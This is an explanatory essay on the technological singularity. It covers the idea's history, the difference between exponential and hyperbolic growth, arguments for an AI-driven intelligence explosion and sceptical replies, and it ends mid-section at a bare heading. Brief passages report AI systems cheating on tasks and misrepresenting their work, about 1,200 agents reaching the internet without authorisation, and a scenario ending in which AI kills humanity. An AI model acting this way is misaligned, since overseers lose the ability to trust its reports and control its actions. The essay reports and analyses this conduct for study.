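# The technological singularity: how likely it is, whether it would transform the world, and how many technologists expect it

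## What a singularity is, and the separate claims inside the idea

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which artificial intelligence drives technological change so fast that ordinary extrapolation gives no idea of what comes afterwards. Writers usually propose that it would happen through an intelligence explosion, in which AI builds better AI, which builds better AI still, with each step taking less time than the last. How likely such a period is, how much of the world it would change, and how many people expect it are separate questions.

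### History of the idea

The earliest known use of the word in this sense is in *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958), an obituary by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam. He recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the acceleration of technology, which seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which people could no longer live in the ways familiar to them. Ulam gave the subject one sentence and did not mention thinking machines. He also did not say which of the two men held the view, though later writers have quoted the sentence as von Neumann's own.

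The idea of thinking machines has a separate origin. Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that once machines began to think they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", a passage that *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) places near the start of a timeline of such ideas. The statistician I. J. Good (1962) imagined teaching a machine its own construction and asking it to design a larger and cheaper one, at which point he expected "an explosive development in science". His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) contains the version that people still quote. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, and Good called the result an intelligence explosion. He wrote that the first such machine would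 be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control, though some later quotations leave out that condition.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, combined Ulam's word with Good's mechanism. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, described "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules", and expected it within a few decades. He considered superhuman intelligence essential. Without it, he foresaw only a glut of new technology that society would never properly absorb. He thought this intelligence could come from something other than a computer program. Large networks might "wake up", people might merge with their machines through close interfaces, or biologists might improve the human brain. As part of his evidence, he reported that writers of "hard" science fiction,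 who try to work out in detail what technology will do, had begun to find that they could not see past a certain point in the future.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the idea to a mass readership. In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he defined the singularity as a future period in which technological change is so rapid and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life. Vinge's essay announces the end of the human era, whereas Kurzweil expects people to survive by merging with the technology. *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) defines the singularity as this merger, the event in which people expand their brains with virtual neurons in the cloud. Kurzweil thinks their minds will improve quickly enough for them to adapt as it happens. Believing in his singularity is therefore rather different from believing in Vinge's.

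### Three meanings that people run together

In 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he founded, sorted discussion of the singularity into three schools, each with a core claim and a stronger one.

Kurzweil is the leading advocate of accelerating change. The core claim is that advances in technology speed up further advances, so change is faster today than it was 500 years ago and the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. In the strong version, technological change follows smooth curves, usually exponential, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when new technologies, including AI, will arrive.

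Vinge's school, the event horizon, holds that humans have been the most intelligent beings on the planet for a hundred thousand years, and that the future will become different in kind once technology improves on human intelligence. Its strong claim is that this future is absolutely unpredictable, because you would have to be as smart as a smarter mind to know what it would do. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the chess computer Deep Blue, whose moves you could predict only if you played at its level. The example also suggests a limit to the claim, since a spectator who can't predict Deep Blue's next move can still expect it to win.

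Another claim is the intelligence explosion, which Yudkowsky attributes to Good and himself. Intelligence is the source of technology, so technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. In the strong version, each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction. The process reaches superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans in virtually every domain) before it meets physical limits.

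The three core claims support one another, but the three strong claims conflict. Suppose a forecaster extends Moore's law, the long-standing regular doubling in the power of computer chips, to 2099 and assumes that smarter-than-human AI arrives before then. The forecast contradicts the strong event horizon claim because it requires predicting what a superhuman mind will do. It also contradicts the strong intelligence explosion claim because progress should stop following the old curve once minds much faster than ours are doing the research.

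A person can consistently accept one meaning and reject the others. An economist can expect technology to keep accelerating by familiar means while doubting that any machine will ever improve itself much by redesigning itself. Someone else may expect human engineers to reach superhuman AI through slow, ordinary work, with no runaway at any stage, and still find life afterwards impossible to picture. Progress could also take people by surprise without accelerating. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) describes a model in which machine intelligence rises in a straight line from a very low level. People barely notice differences among machines far below them, so for a long time nothing seems to happen. Then machine intelligence passes through the narrow range of human ability and keeps rising.

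Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, counted nine meanings in the literature, though he found that most of them fell into the same three groupings. One of the nine means nearly the opposite of the rest. It defines the singularity as the inflexion point of an S-shaped curve, when progress is fastest and begins to slow. He added that writers differ over whether the event is local or global (one machine or small group pulling ahead, or the whole economy advancing together) and over whether it takes as long as a computation or a historical era.

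### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

The mathematics behind the metaphor causes a confusion of its own. Let x be some quantity that grows, such as the efficiency of AI software. If it grows in proportion to its own size,

dx/dt = kx,

the growth is exponential and the doubling time is constant, at about 0.69/k. Kurzweil's parable for this is a lake where lily pads double every few days. They cover less than 1 percent of the water when the owner leaves on holiday. Seven doublings multiply them 128-fold, and he returns to a covered lake and dead fish. It looks to him like an explosion, but the doubling time never changed. Nor does an exponential curve have a special point at which it takes off. The "knee" that Kurzweil marks on his chart moves if one redraws the chart to a different scale.

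Now raise x to a power slightly above one:

dx/dt = kx^(1+ε), with ε greater than zero.

Each doubling now takes only 2^(−ε) times as long as the one before. The doubling times therefore form a shrinking series with a finite sum, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. If x starts at x₀ at time 0, it reaches infinity at t* = 1/(εkx₀^ε). This is hyperbolic growth, and t* is a singularity in the mathematical sense.

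The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave a simple example in 1985, which Toby Ord retells in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Suppose computer speeds double in two years, and suppose AI researchers running on those same computers do all the work of improving them. After the first doubling the researchers think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next takes half a year, and the series ends after four years. That is the case ε = 1. A much smaller ε gives the same kind of ending later on, as a short calculation shows for three processes whose first doubling takes two years:

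| Growth | 8-fold | about 1,000-fold | about 1,000,000-fold | infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential (ε = 0) | 6 years | 20 years | 40 years | never |
| Hyperbolic, ε = 0.1 | 5.6 years | 14.9 years | 22.4 years | 29.9 years |
| Hyperbolic, ε = 1 | 3.5 years | just under 4 years | just under 4 years | 4 years |

The growth patterns in the first two rows are hard to tell apart early on. They reach an eightfold rise about five months apart, a gap that noisy data could easily hide, but one of them reaches infinity thirty years out.

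No real quantity becomes infinite. The economist Michael Kremer modelled the long history of world population with equations in which a larger population produces more ideas and better technology supports a larger population. Sandberg shows that these equations combine into a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date, but actual population growth fell below that path in the 1970s. As a quantity grows, some factor that was negligible at first always begins to matter, such as a shortage of resources or people choosing smaller families. Physics also limits growth. Even a civilisation expanding at the speed of light can reach a volume that grows only with the cube of time.

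Ord works out a further obstacle for AI in detail. Self-improvement proceeds in rounds, and each round takes time, because someone or something must design the new system, train it and perhaps manufacture new chips. If no round can be shorter than some minimum, only finitely many rounds fit before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so the total stays finite however large the gains per round. Growth can still be faster than exponential, and Ord thinks feedback loops normally produce very rapid growth that stays finite at every date.

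Hardly anyone in the field expects a literal infinity. Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that growth rates would "still be finite", and in his 2024 book he calls the word "singularity" a metaphor. Critics who dismiss the singularity because infinities are unphysical are rejecting a claim that, according to Sandberg, few if any people make. The infinity in the model means that some new factor must take over before t*. How far the quantity climbs before then matters most. A curve that flattens after a tenfold gain may begin identically to one that flattens after a millionfold gain, and nobody can tell from the equation alone which curve they are on.

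### Four claims

The statement that AI will bring a world-changing singularity, and that people should act on it today, contains at least four claims:

1. AI reaches human level, in the sense of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches people across most intellectual tasks.
2. That AI then accelerates its own progress, through what writers call recursive self-improvement: AI systems designing their successors with little or no human involvement. (Ord uses the phrase more loosely, to include cases where humans still do almost all the work.)
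3. The acceleration spreads out of the laboratory and transforms the whole world.
4. All this happens soon enough to matter to decisions made now.

Someone can accept any of these claims without accepting the next. Each improvement to human-level AI might be harder than the last, so that the AI's extra labour only keeps progress at its old pace. AI software might improve explosively while farming, building and medical trials stay about as slow as they were. The whole sequence might also happen, but not for two centuries.

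Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives the first claim, human-level AI, a probability of 0.8. She gives the second an even chance if the first is true, and the third an even chance if the first two are true. The probability of all three is then 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2. Adding the fourth claim, also at an even chance if the others are true, lowers it to 0.1. She would count as a believer in a poll about the first claim alone but as a sceptic in a poll about the whole idea, with the same views in both.

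Each probability must be conditional on the earlier claims being true. A transformed economy is more likely if AI has already reached human level and begun to speed up its own development, so multiplying unconditional probabilities gives too small a product. There are also other ways the third claim could come true. Human-level AI could transform the world by doing a great deal of ordinary work, without runaway progress in AI research. In the example, there is a 0.4 chance that AI reaches human level but does not accelerate its own development. If the world is transformed in one out of five such cases, that adds 0.08, raising the probability of a transformed world from 0.2 to 0.28.

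### What "globally transformative" would look like in numbers

The third claim needs a threshold, because otherwise any large change will seem to satisfy it. A globally transformative technology changes life and production worldwide at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Economists usually measure this by the growth of world output. Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, says the world economy has grown by about 3 percent a year since 1900, and calls growth ten times faster, 30 percent a year, explosive. Open Philanthropy, the philanthropic foundation he worked for, set a similar threshold. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, which it published, cites a definition of transformative AI as AI that makes world output grow by 20 to 30 percent a year.

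At 3 percent annual growth, output doubles in about 23 years. At 30 percent, it doubles in about 2.6. Over a decade, the first rate makes the world economy a third larger and the second makes it nearly fourteen times larger. Over 25 years, the first roughly doubles it and the second multiplies it by about 700. Growth accelerates during the move from the lower rate to the higher one, but a steady 30 percent is still exponential growth, with a constant doubling time and output that remains finite at any date.

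Some uses of the word that sound modest still imply explosive growth. Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 2* treats the singularity as the second half of the information technology revolution, in which the revolution extends to most physical and intellectual work. It estimates that after a transition of about a decade, the economy would grow by 70 to 100 percent a year. That is two to three times the threshold for explosive growth, and the world economy would double every year or so.

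Economic output is not a measure of everything "singularity" has meant. Vinge's horizon is not defined by a growth rate, and an AI that upset the balance of military power could change the world considerably before the change appeared in economic statistics. But people can forecast growth, survey expectations of it and bet on it, and anyone who expects a singularity but also expects world output to keep growing at 3 percent needs to explain where the transformation would show up.

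## The case for expecting a singularity

The argument for a singularity starts from Good's passage about the ultraintelligent machine. It uses no data on computers or economies, only a claim about what a sufficiently able designer could do:

1. An ultraintelligent machine can outdo any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine can therefore design a better machine than people can, and so a better machine than the one people built, namely itself.
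4. That better machine can design a better one still, and the process repeats.
5. Machine intelligence therefore pulls far ahead of human intelligence.

Good stated all of this except step 4, which he left implicit, as Ord observes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Yet the argument depends most on step 4, because repeated improvements can shrink. If each machine is 10 percent better than the last, the fiftieth redesign is about 117 times better than the original. But if the first redesign gains 10 percent, the next 5, the next 2.5 and so on, the machines never get more than about 21 percent better than the original. Good gives no reason in the passage to expect steady gains.

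Step 3 has a smaller gap. Good's machine is better than any one person, but thousands of people build a modern AI system together, and a machine that outperforms each of them might still achieve less than they do as a group. People who make the case today reply that a company could run a great many copies of the machine at once.

### Chalmers's version

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers rebuilt the argument so that readers could question each step separately. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as a human being and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His premises are:

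1. There will be AI, before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

If all three premises are true, there will be AI++ before too long. Each premise, and therefore the conclusion, is qualified by "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Chalmers's examples are disasters, disinclination and active prevention, so a nuclear war or a treaty against building such machines would count.

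For the first premise he points out that blind evolution produced human intelligence, which suggests that engineers who can plan ahead should be able to produce it too. Engineers might also copy the workings of a brain in software. The second premise depends on how they get there. If they reach human level by a method that they can extend, such as writing better programs or running them on faster machines, then more of the same takes them past it. (Having children creates human-level intelligence as well, but it is not a method that anyone can extend in this way.)

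The third premise repeats the step, and Chalmers supports it with an assumption Good left out. This proportionality thesis is that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If it is true, the gains don't shrink. Chalmers believes it because small differences between designers seem to produce large differences in what they design. The difference between Alan Turing's brain and an average one was presumably slight, yet Turing helped to invent the computer. The example is suggestive, but it compares people working on a young problem, so it gives little idea of how far a slightly better designer gets once earlier designers have made the easy improvements. Chalmers himself listed diminishing returns among the obstacles to his argument.

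He also noted that the machines need to get better at more than designing machines. An AI might become superb at writing its successor and remain mediocre at medicine or diplomacy. In that case the argument supports an explosion in only one skill, and predicting a changed world requires the further assumption that other skills improve along with it.

Chalmers took "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so someone can accept every premise and still think that nobody now alive will see AI++. People who expect a singularity turn to other evidence for dates.

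### Extrapolating from economic history

Some who expect a singularity point to the history of growth. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, the economist Robin Hanson (2000) fitted curves to a two-million-year series for world product. Nobody measured output in prehistory, so most of the series rests on estimates of population. In an earlier version of the paper, Hanson (1998) explains that the economist Brad De Long had joined standard figures for world product to older population figures, and that he himself then adjusted De Long's series to newer estimates of prehistoric population.

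Three periods of exponential growth (hunting, farming and industry) fit the world product series well. World product grew by a factor of a few hundred in each period, and about a hundred times faster than in the one before. Hanson wrote that this pattern, if it continues, "weakly suggests" that a new period might begin within a century, with a doubling time of days.

The figures in Hanson (1998), *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a mailing-list message, illustrate the reasoning behind such a forecast. Hanson put the doubling time of the industrial economy at 15 years and its age at about a century, which implies that output had grown about a hundredfold. Two more doublings, over thirty years, would bring the total to about four hundredfold, the growth at which earlier modes gave way to faster ones. If the next mode were a hundred times faster, its doubling time would be 55 days. Hanson's own range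 for the new doubling time was wider, between one month and four years, and he expected the change in the next 50 years or so. Two years later, he wrote of a change within a century and a doubling time of days. Three modes provide only two transitions, too few to fix a date or a speed very closely.

In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for Open Philanthropy, David Roodman fitted a single growth rule to world output since 10,000 BCE, whereas Hanson had assumed separate modes with constant growth in each. Roodman's rule makes the growth rate depend on the current level of output and adds random shocks. He let the data determine whether a larger economy grows faster, and they indicated that it does, which puts output on a hyperbolic path that reaches infinity at a finite date. Most of the historical observations fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's predictions.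 Projected forward, the model makes an explosion almost inevitable, with 2047 as the median year. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, by a colleague of his, restates the result as a 50 percent chance that world output will be growing by at least 30 percent a year by 2043.

Roodman called his approach a radically outside view because he looked only at the overall pattern and ignored what is known about particular technologies. He did not believe that output would become infinite, but he concluded that if the patterns of history continue, some sort of economic explosion is likely, most plausibly through AI. He also concluded that human history is less stable than a few generations of steady growth make it appear.

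Those few generations are the problem with his fit. His colleague notes that growth has not increased since about 1880, and Open Philanthropy describes growth in output per person in the leading economies as constant for 150 years. At 3 percent a year, world output has risen about 40-fold since 1900. If, for illustration, the growth rate rose with the square root of output, it should now be about six times what it was then, and it is nowhere near that. Hanson's version does not have this problem, since he expects constant growth within a mode. A new mode also would not show up in the statistics early on. If a new kind of production made up a thousandth of world output and doubled every month, it would take ten months to match everything else combined, and a statistician would see little unusual until the last few of those months. The drawback of Hanson's version is that steady growth is not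 evidence for or against a coming explosion.

Roodman's colleague explains the slowdown in a way that supports the case for a singularity. If new ideas get harder to find, keeping technology growing at a constant exponential rate takes an exponentially growing number of people to look for them. For most of history, the loop between population and ideas in Kremer's model supplied those people. The loop broke with the demographic transition, when richer families began to have fewer children. Output kept growing, but it no longer increased the number of people who have ideas.

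AI could close the loop again. If machines can do the work of researchers, an economy can turn output into more researchers by building more computers, much faster than any population ever grew. This theory fits both the past ten thousand years of acceleration and the past 150 years of steady growth. But it now predicts an explosion on the condition that AI can take over human work, so the historical growth curve can't give a date by itself. The argument from history also needs the first of the four earlier claims, human-level AI.

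### AI companies automating their own research

The current case for expecting a singularity starts from what is happening inside AI companies. Its most prominent statement is *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), which 22 researchers published in September 2026. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the neural networks on which current AI is built, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. They wrote in a personal capacity, according to *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026), a news report on the paper. Pachocki and Clark can see evidence that outsiders can't, but they also help run companies that are trying to automate AI R&D.

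They use "intelligence explosion" in a more limited sense than Good did, to mean an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. In their account, AI systems get better and faster at research, which effectively enlarges the research workforce. That workforce then builds better AI systems, which enlarge the workforce again.

The argument focuses on software (algorithms, training data and the code that runs them) because a company can use an improved AI system to develop the next one almost immediately, whereas a better chip has to wait for factories. By one estimate, if AI matched expert researchers at about the running cost of today's systems, a single leading developer could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers on the computers it already has, compared with the thousands such companies now employ. Even at the present pace of efficiency gains,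 a fully automated workforce would then grow 100-fold over months or years, while the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

Better chips have long helped engineers design better chips, but people still did most of the work, and they did not get faster when the chips did. Chan and colleagues think AI differs because it replaces people in more and more of the process, so each improvement in software speeds up a larger share of the work that leads to the next.

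The automation of AI research is already well under way. Anthropic reports that AI wrote over 80 percent of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. AI completed 26 percent of the company's research and development with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1 percent in March. The best systems can now finish AI research tasks that take human experts hours or days, whereas in 2023 they could manage only tasks that take seconds. Some researchers tentatively extrapolate from these trends that AI will be able to carry out research projects lasting months by mid-2028. They think the possibility of full automation within the next few years should be taken seriously, but they don't predict it.

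The figures for code and supervision levels are Anthropic's own, and writing 80 percent of its code with AI does not make a company progress five times as fast, because writing code is only part of research. Chan and colleagues acknowledge such gaps, noting that current systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work. OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some research debugging problems that experienced people can solve in hours or days, and success on benchmarks does not always make people more productive. Chan and colleagues judge that the gains from automation have not yet reached the level that would set off an explosion, though newer systems are probably getting close.

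They also list what could hold progress back even after AI does all the research:

| Obstacle | Why it might slow progress | What Chan and colleagues make of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns | Easy discoveries run out, and extra researchers duplicate one another's work | Probably would not prevent an explosion, but the data are few and the models simple |
| Computing power | Researchers need it to test ideas | Mixed |
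| Data | The internet's supply is growing too slowly to sustain even current progress past 2028 | Varies by field, since AI can generate and check its own attempts in mathematics and coding more easily than in biology |
| Tasks that resist automation | People would still have to do them, at human speed | Indirect, and favourable only if automation advances fast enough |
| Slow processes | A large training run can take three months or more | No direct evidence |

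The finding on diminishing returns supports their case most strongly, and it rests on estimates of how much AI software improves for a given increase in research effort. The rest of the evidence mostly leaves the question open. Chan and colleagues conclude that there is a coherent path to an explosion, consistent with current knowledge, and that the stakes justify preparing for it. GovAI, the research organisation that employs the paper's lead author, likewise describes the evidence as preliminary and an explosion as possible. The paper is good evidence that eminent people inside and outside the companies consider an explosion possible soon, but it is not a forecast by 22 experts that one will happen.

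### The AI 2027 scenario and its authors' current forecast

The AI Futures Project, a small research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has gone further and attached dates. Its *AI 2027* scenario, published in April 2025, imagines an American company called OpenBrain that uses AI to build AI:

1. By March 2027 the company has a superhuman coder, an AI that does the programming in AI research better than its best engineers.
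2. Many copies of the coder speed up the rest of the research, and the company soon has a superhuman AI researcher, which can also decide which ideas to pursue.
3. The automated researchers design their own successors, and superintelligence arrives before the end of 2027.
4. The company and the US government learn that the AI may not share their goals and must decide whether to slow down. The scenario has a separate ending for each decision.

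In one ending, AI kills everyone by mid-2030 to make room for solar panels and data centres, as described in the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. If people manage to give the AI the right goals, a few dozen technology executives and government officials by default hold most of the power, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a post by one of the scenario's authors.

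A supporter of the scenario, commenting on the AI newsletter Interconnects, estimates that people without AI help would need perhaps five years for the step from superhuman coder to researcher. If the coders made the work go ten times faster, it would take six months, and the new researchers would then shorten the next step by even more. The dates therefore depend heavily on how much a superhuman coder speeds up research as a whole. If it only doubled the pace, the same step would take two and a half years, and the events the scenario places in 2027 would extend into the 2030s.

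By the time AI 2027 was published, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had moved to 2028, although he still considered 2027 the most likely single year. His co-authors had later medians, and Astral Codex Ten suggests treating the scenario as roughly the 80th percentile for speed. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns* reports that the group's revised model of December 2025 put autonomous coding in the 2030s and superintelligence in 2034, while Kokotajlo's own estimate was around 2030.

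The forecasts then shifted back toward earlier dates. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, mainly because the length of coding task that AI can complete was doubling faster than they had thought. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shortened the forecasts slightly again.

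The largest change came on 10 November in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, subtitled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development by much. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given an even chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. The group also gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

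A single report did more than anything else to change their minds. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI and worked out what it implied by several methods:

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
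|---|---|
| The group's full model, keeping only the runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up gained per point on an index of AI capability | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures for the share of work it has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending AI's reported boost to staff productivity exponentially | Mid-2028 |

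These five results agree fairly well, but they are not independent. They rely repeatedly on measurements from the same few companies, and an error in METR's estimate would affect more than one row. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3-fold to 3-fold. The February date moves later if the model must also match an estimate for May 2026.

In August, a speed-up this large by November had less than a 4 percent chance under even the most aggressive version of the group's model. The model may have underestimated the speed-up, the measurement may be too high, or both. Lifland and colleagues considered how their model might have gone wrong but reached no firm conclusion. They published quickly because they thought the subject was urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though they doubted any would change the main result.

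The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who shares most of this outlook, agrees in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the predicted dates should move earlier, but he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than one possibility.

### What would have to be true

The practical counterpart of Chalmers's proportionality thesis is now that AI systems that do research must improve their successors fast enough to make up for ideas becoming harder to find. They also need to test those ideas. If experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data that Chan and colleagues cite suggest that software alone can't produce an explosion. It might if small experiments are enough to show what will work at large scale, but nobody outside the companies has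 the figures to settle this.

Training time is another obstacle to rapid progress. If each new generation of AI needs a three-month training run and the runs can't overlap, there can be only four generations a year. Compressing ten years of progress into one would then require each generation to advance as far as AI now does in two and a half years. Companies can avoid some of the delay by improving a model after its main training run, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how much they can improve it this way.

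If the software loop failed, the case for a singularity would be weaker but would not disappear. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes that loop from two others, one in which AI improves chip design and one in which AI helps to manufacture more chips. These two depend on laboratories and factories, so they should run more slowly, but they could continue after the software loop had run out of easy gains. An explosion that took ten or twenty years would be too slow to fit a forecast of 2027, but it could still transform the world.

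For that to happen, the gains have to spread beyond AI research. AI learns fastest in fields such as coding and mathematics, where a computer can check answers immediately, but most work in the economy can't be checked that way. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes an intelligence explosion followed by a technology explosion and then an industrial one, but each later stage is a further claim with its own obstacles. Chan and colleagues concede that even AI superior to people at everything might not speed up technology much, because experiments take time, new materials need supply chains and new technologies have to comply with regulations.

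Finally, people have to let it happen. The AI Futures Project's forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, though the group urges companies and governments to bring one about. Chalmers lists such a slowdown among his defeaters. Some slowing has already occurred. Stan reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after about 1,200 of its agents had reached the internet without authorisation. If such pauses spread, 2027 could pass without a superhuman AI researcher, and the forecast would be neither right nor wrong because its assumption would not have held.

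## The case for gradual change, or for no singularity at all

Sceptics about the singularity disagree among themselves. Some expect AI to become extremely powerful but think the world will take decades to absorb it. Others think AI research can't speed itself up for long, so runaway improvement will never begin. Different evidence would refute each view. If a laboratory automated its own research next year and improved its AI a thousandfold, the second group would be wrong, but the first could still be right about the world outside the laboratory.

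### Powerful AI without a sudden break

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest argument for gradual change in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They use "normal" to include technologies as important as electricity and the internet. They expect AI to eventually transform the world as much as the industrial revolution did, but not suddenly.

Their argument follows a technology from the laboratory into the economy. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote talk to machine learning researchers, divides the journey into four stages and illustrates them with software:

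1. Researchers improve the methods, and models gain new capabilities. This is happening quickly.
2. Companies build products on the models. Programmers mostly work through coding agents, which someone had to design, and seldom with a bare language model.
3. Early users find out what the products are good for. Many programmers began by "vibe coding", then found that production software needs more careful methods.
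4. Organisations, professions and laws adapt. He thinks this takes decades and has not really started, even in software.

His example of the last stage is the electric factory. A steam-powered factory had one huge engine that drove every machine through belts and gears. Owners first replaced the steam engine with an electric generator, and the results disappointed them. The large gains came once they supplied power wherever it was needed and arranged the floor as an assembly line. These changes also required new labour laws and new ways of training and hiring. This took about 40 years, and a better generator would have done little to speed it up.

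Faster progress in AI laboratories likewise mainly speeds up the first stage. However quickly AI proposes a new drug, clinical trials often need thousands of people and 10 to 15 years. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, add that air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the enormous cost of not modernising it. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, similarly complain that writers who forecast AGI treat it as an alchemist's solvent that will dissolve human institutions and leave only progress behind.

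Caution about AI can also be sensible. An agent that scores 70 percent on a benchmark might succeed every time on the same 70 percent of tasks, and a company could safely hand those over. Or it might fail unpredictably three times in ten on any task, so that someone has to check everything. None of the agent benchmarks that Narayanan's team examined distinguished between these two cases. The team measured reliability separately and found that, across models released over about two years, it rose by only five or ten percentage points, while accuracy rose dramatically.

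One reply is that AI, unlike an electric motor, might be able to redesign a factory. Capable AI could plan the reorganisation, write the software and train the staff, and new firms built around AI could displace older ones that adapt too slowly. This weakens the comparison with electricity for work that is mostly thinking, but much less so for clinical trials or building permits, which are slowed by human biology or by rules that people have reasons to keep. Adoption figures so far can't settle the matter, because they describe AI that can't yet carry out such a reorganisation by itself.

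A harder problem for the gradual view is that an AI company can use a better model to help build the next one without waiting for hospitals or courts to adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many limits on AI's power lie outside the system, so an AI can't remove them by improving its own design. Narayanan treats self-improvement, humanlike ability, the ability to do economically valuable work and superintelligence as separate achievements, none of which guarantees the others. A company might claim self-improvement because its AI had tried many small changes to its own design and kept the ones that worked, but that would fall far short of replacing the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people worldwide who improve AI.

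This is a good argument against the view that automating research would necessarily transform the economy. It is less reassuring about an AI that is exceptionally good at hacking or designing weapons, because such an AI could change the world before most firms had adopted it.

The two researchers also sound less sure now that self-improvement is far off. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the AI community was "nowhere close" to it, and conceded that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if someone achieved it. By July 2026, Narayanan was asking his audience to suppose that it happened within a year, though he was not very worried about it. "Nowhere close" is now hard to defend, given the share of its research that Anthropic says it has automated. A narrower claim remains in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an August 2026 essay in Narayanan and Kapoor's list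 *At a glance*, but the essay relies on two case studies, which are little evidence either way.

Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions could soon prove wrong. They say the world in 2027 will look much as it did in 2025. This prediction and the AI Futures Project's forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 could both come true, because such a system could exist inside one company while daily life elsewhere hardly changed.

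Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Computers gain a decisive advantage in chess from enormous amounts of calculation, but they think good human forecasters are already close to the lowest possible error. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote AI 2027, objects that evolution never selected people for accurate forecasting, so there is no reason to think they have reached the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor respond that human ability includes people's tools, among them AI, and keeps improving as the tools do. This is a fair point about human ability, but it makes their prediction harder to test, because if the human team may use the best AI available, AI alone can win only when the people make the forecast worse.

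### What a runaway would require

Other sceptics deny that machine intelligence would grow in a runaway way. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that machines can have general intelligence and may approach the human level. He rejects the hypothesis's assumption about growth, which is that self-improving machines will become more intelligent at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people and control humanity's future.

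Such growth would have to stay very fast for a long time. At 2 percent a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to rise a thousandfold. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's model in *Superintelligence* (2014), it approaches infinity after 18 months. Thorstad argues that such an unusual claim starts with a low probability, and that to raise it, advocates need many strong reasons beyond showing that the growth is physically possible.

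The more growth someone claims, the lower the starting probability should be. The explosion that Chan and colleagues describe could end after a tenfold or hundredfold gain, well short of the growth Thorstad has in mind. He accepts that falling research productivity may not seriously threaten work that takes us "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". The singularity hypothesis, as he defines it, could therefore be false even if a more modest explosion occurred.

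### Rising difficulty

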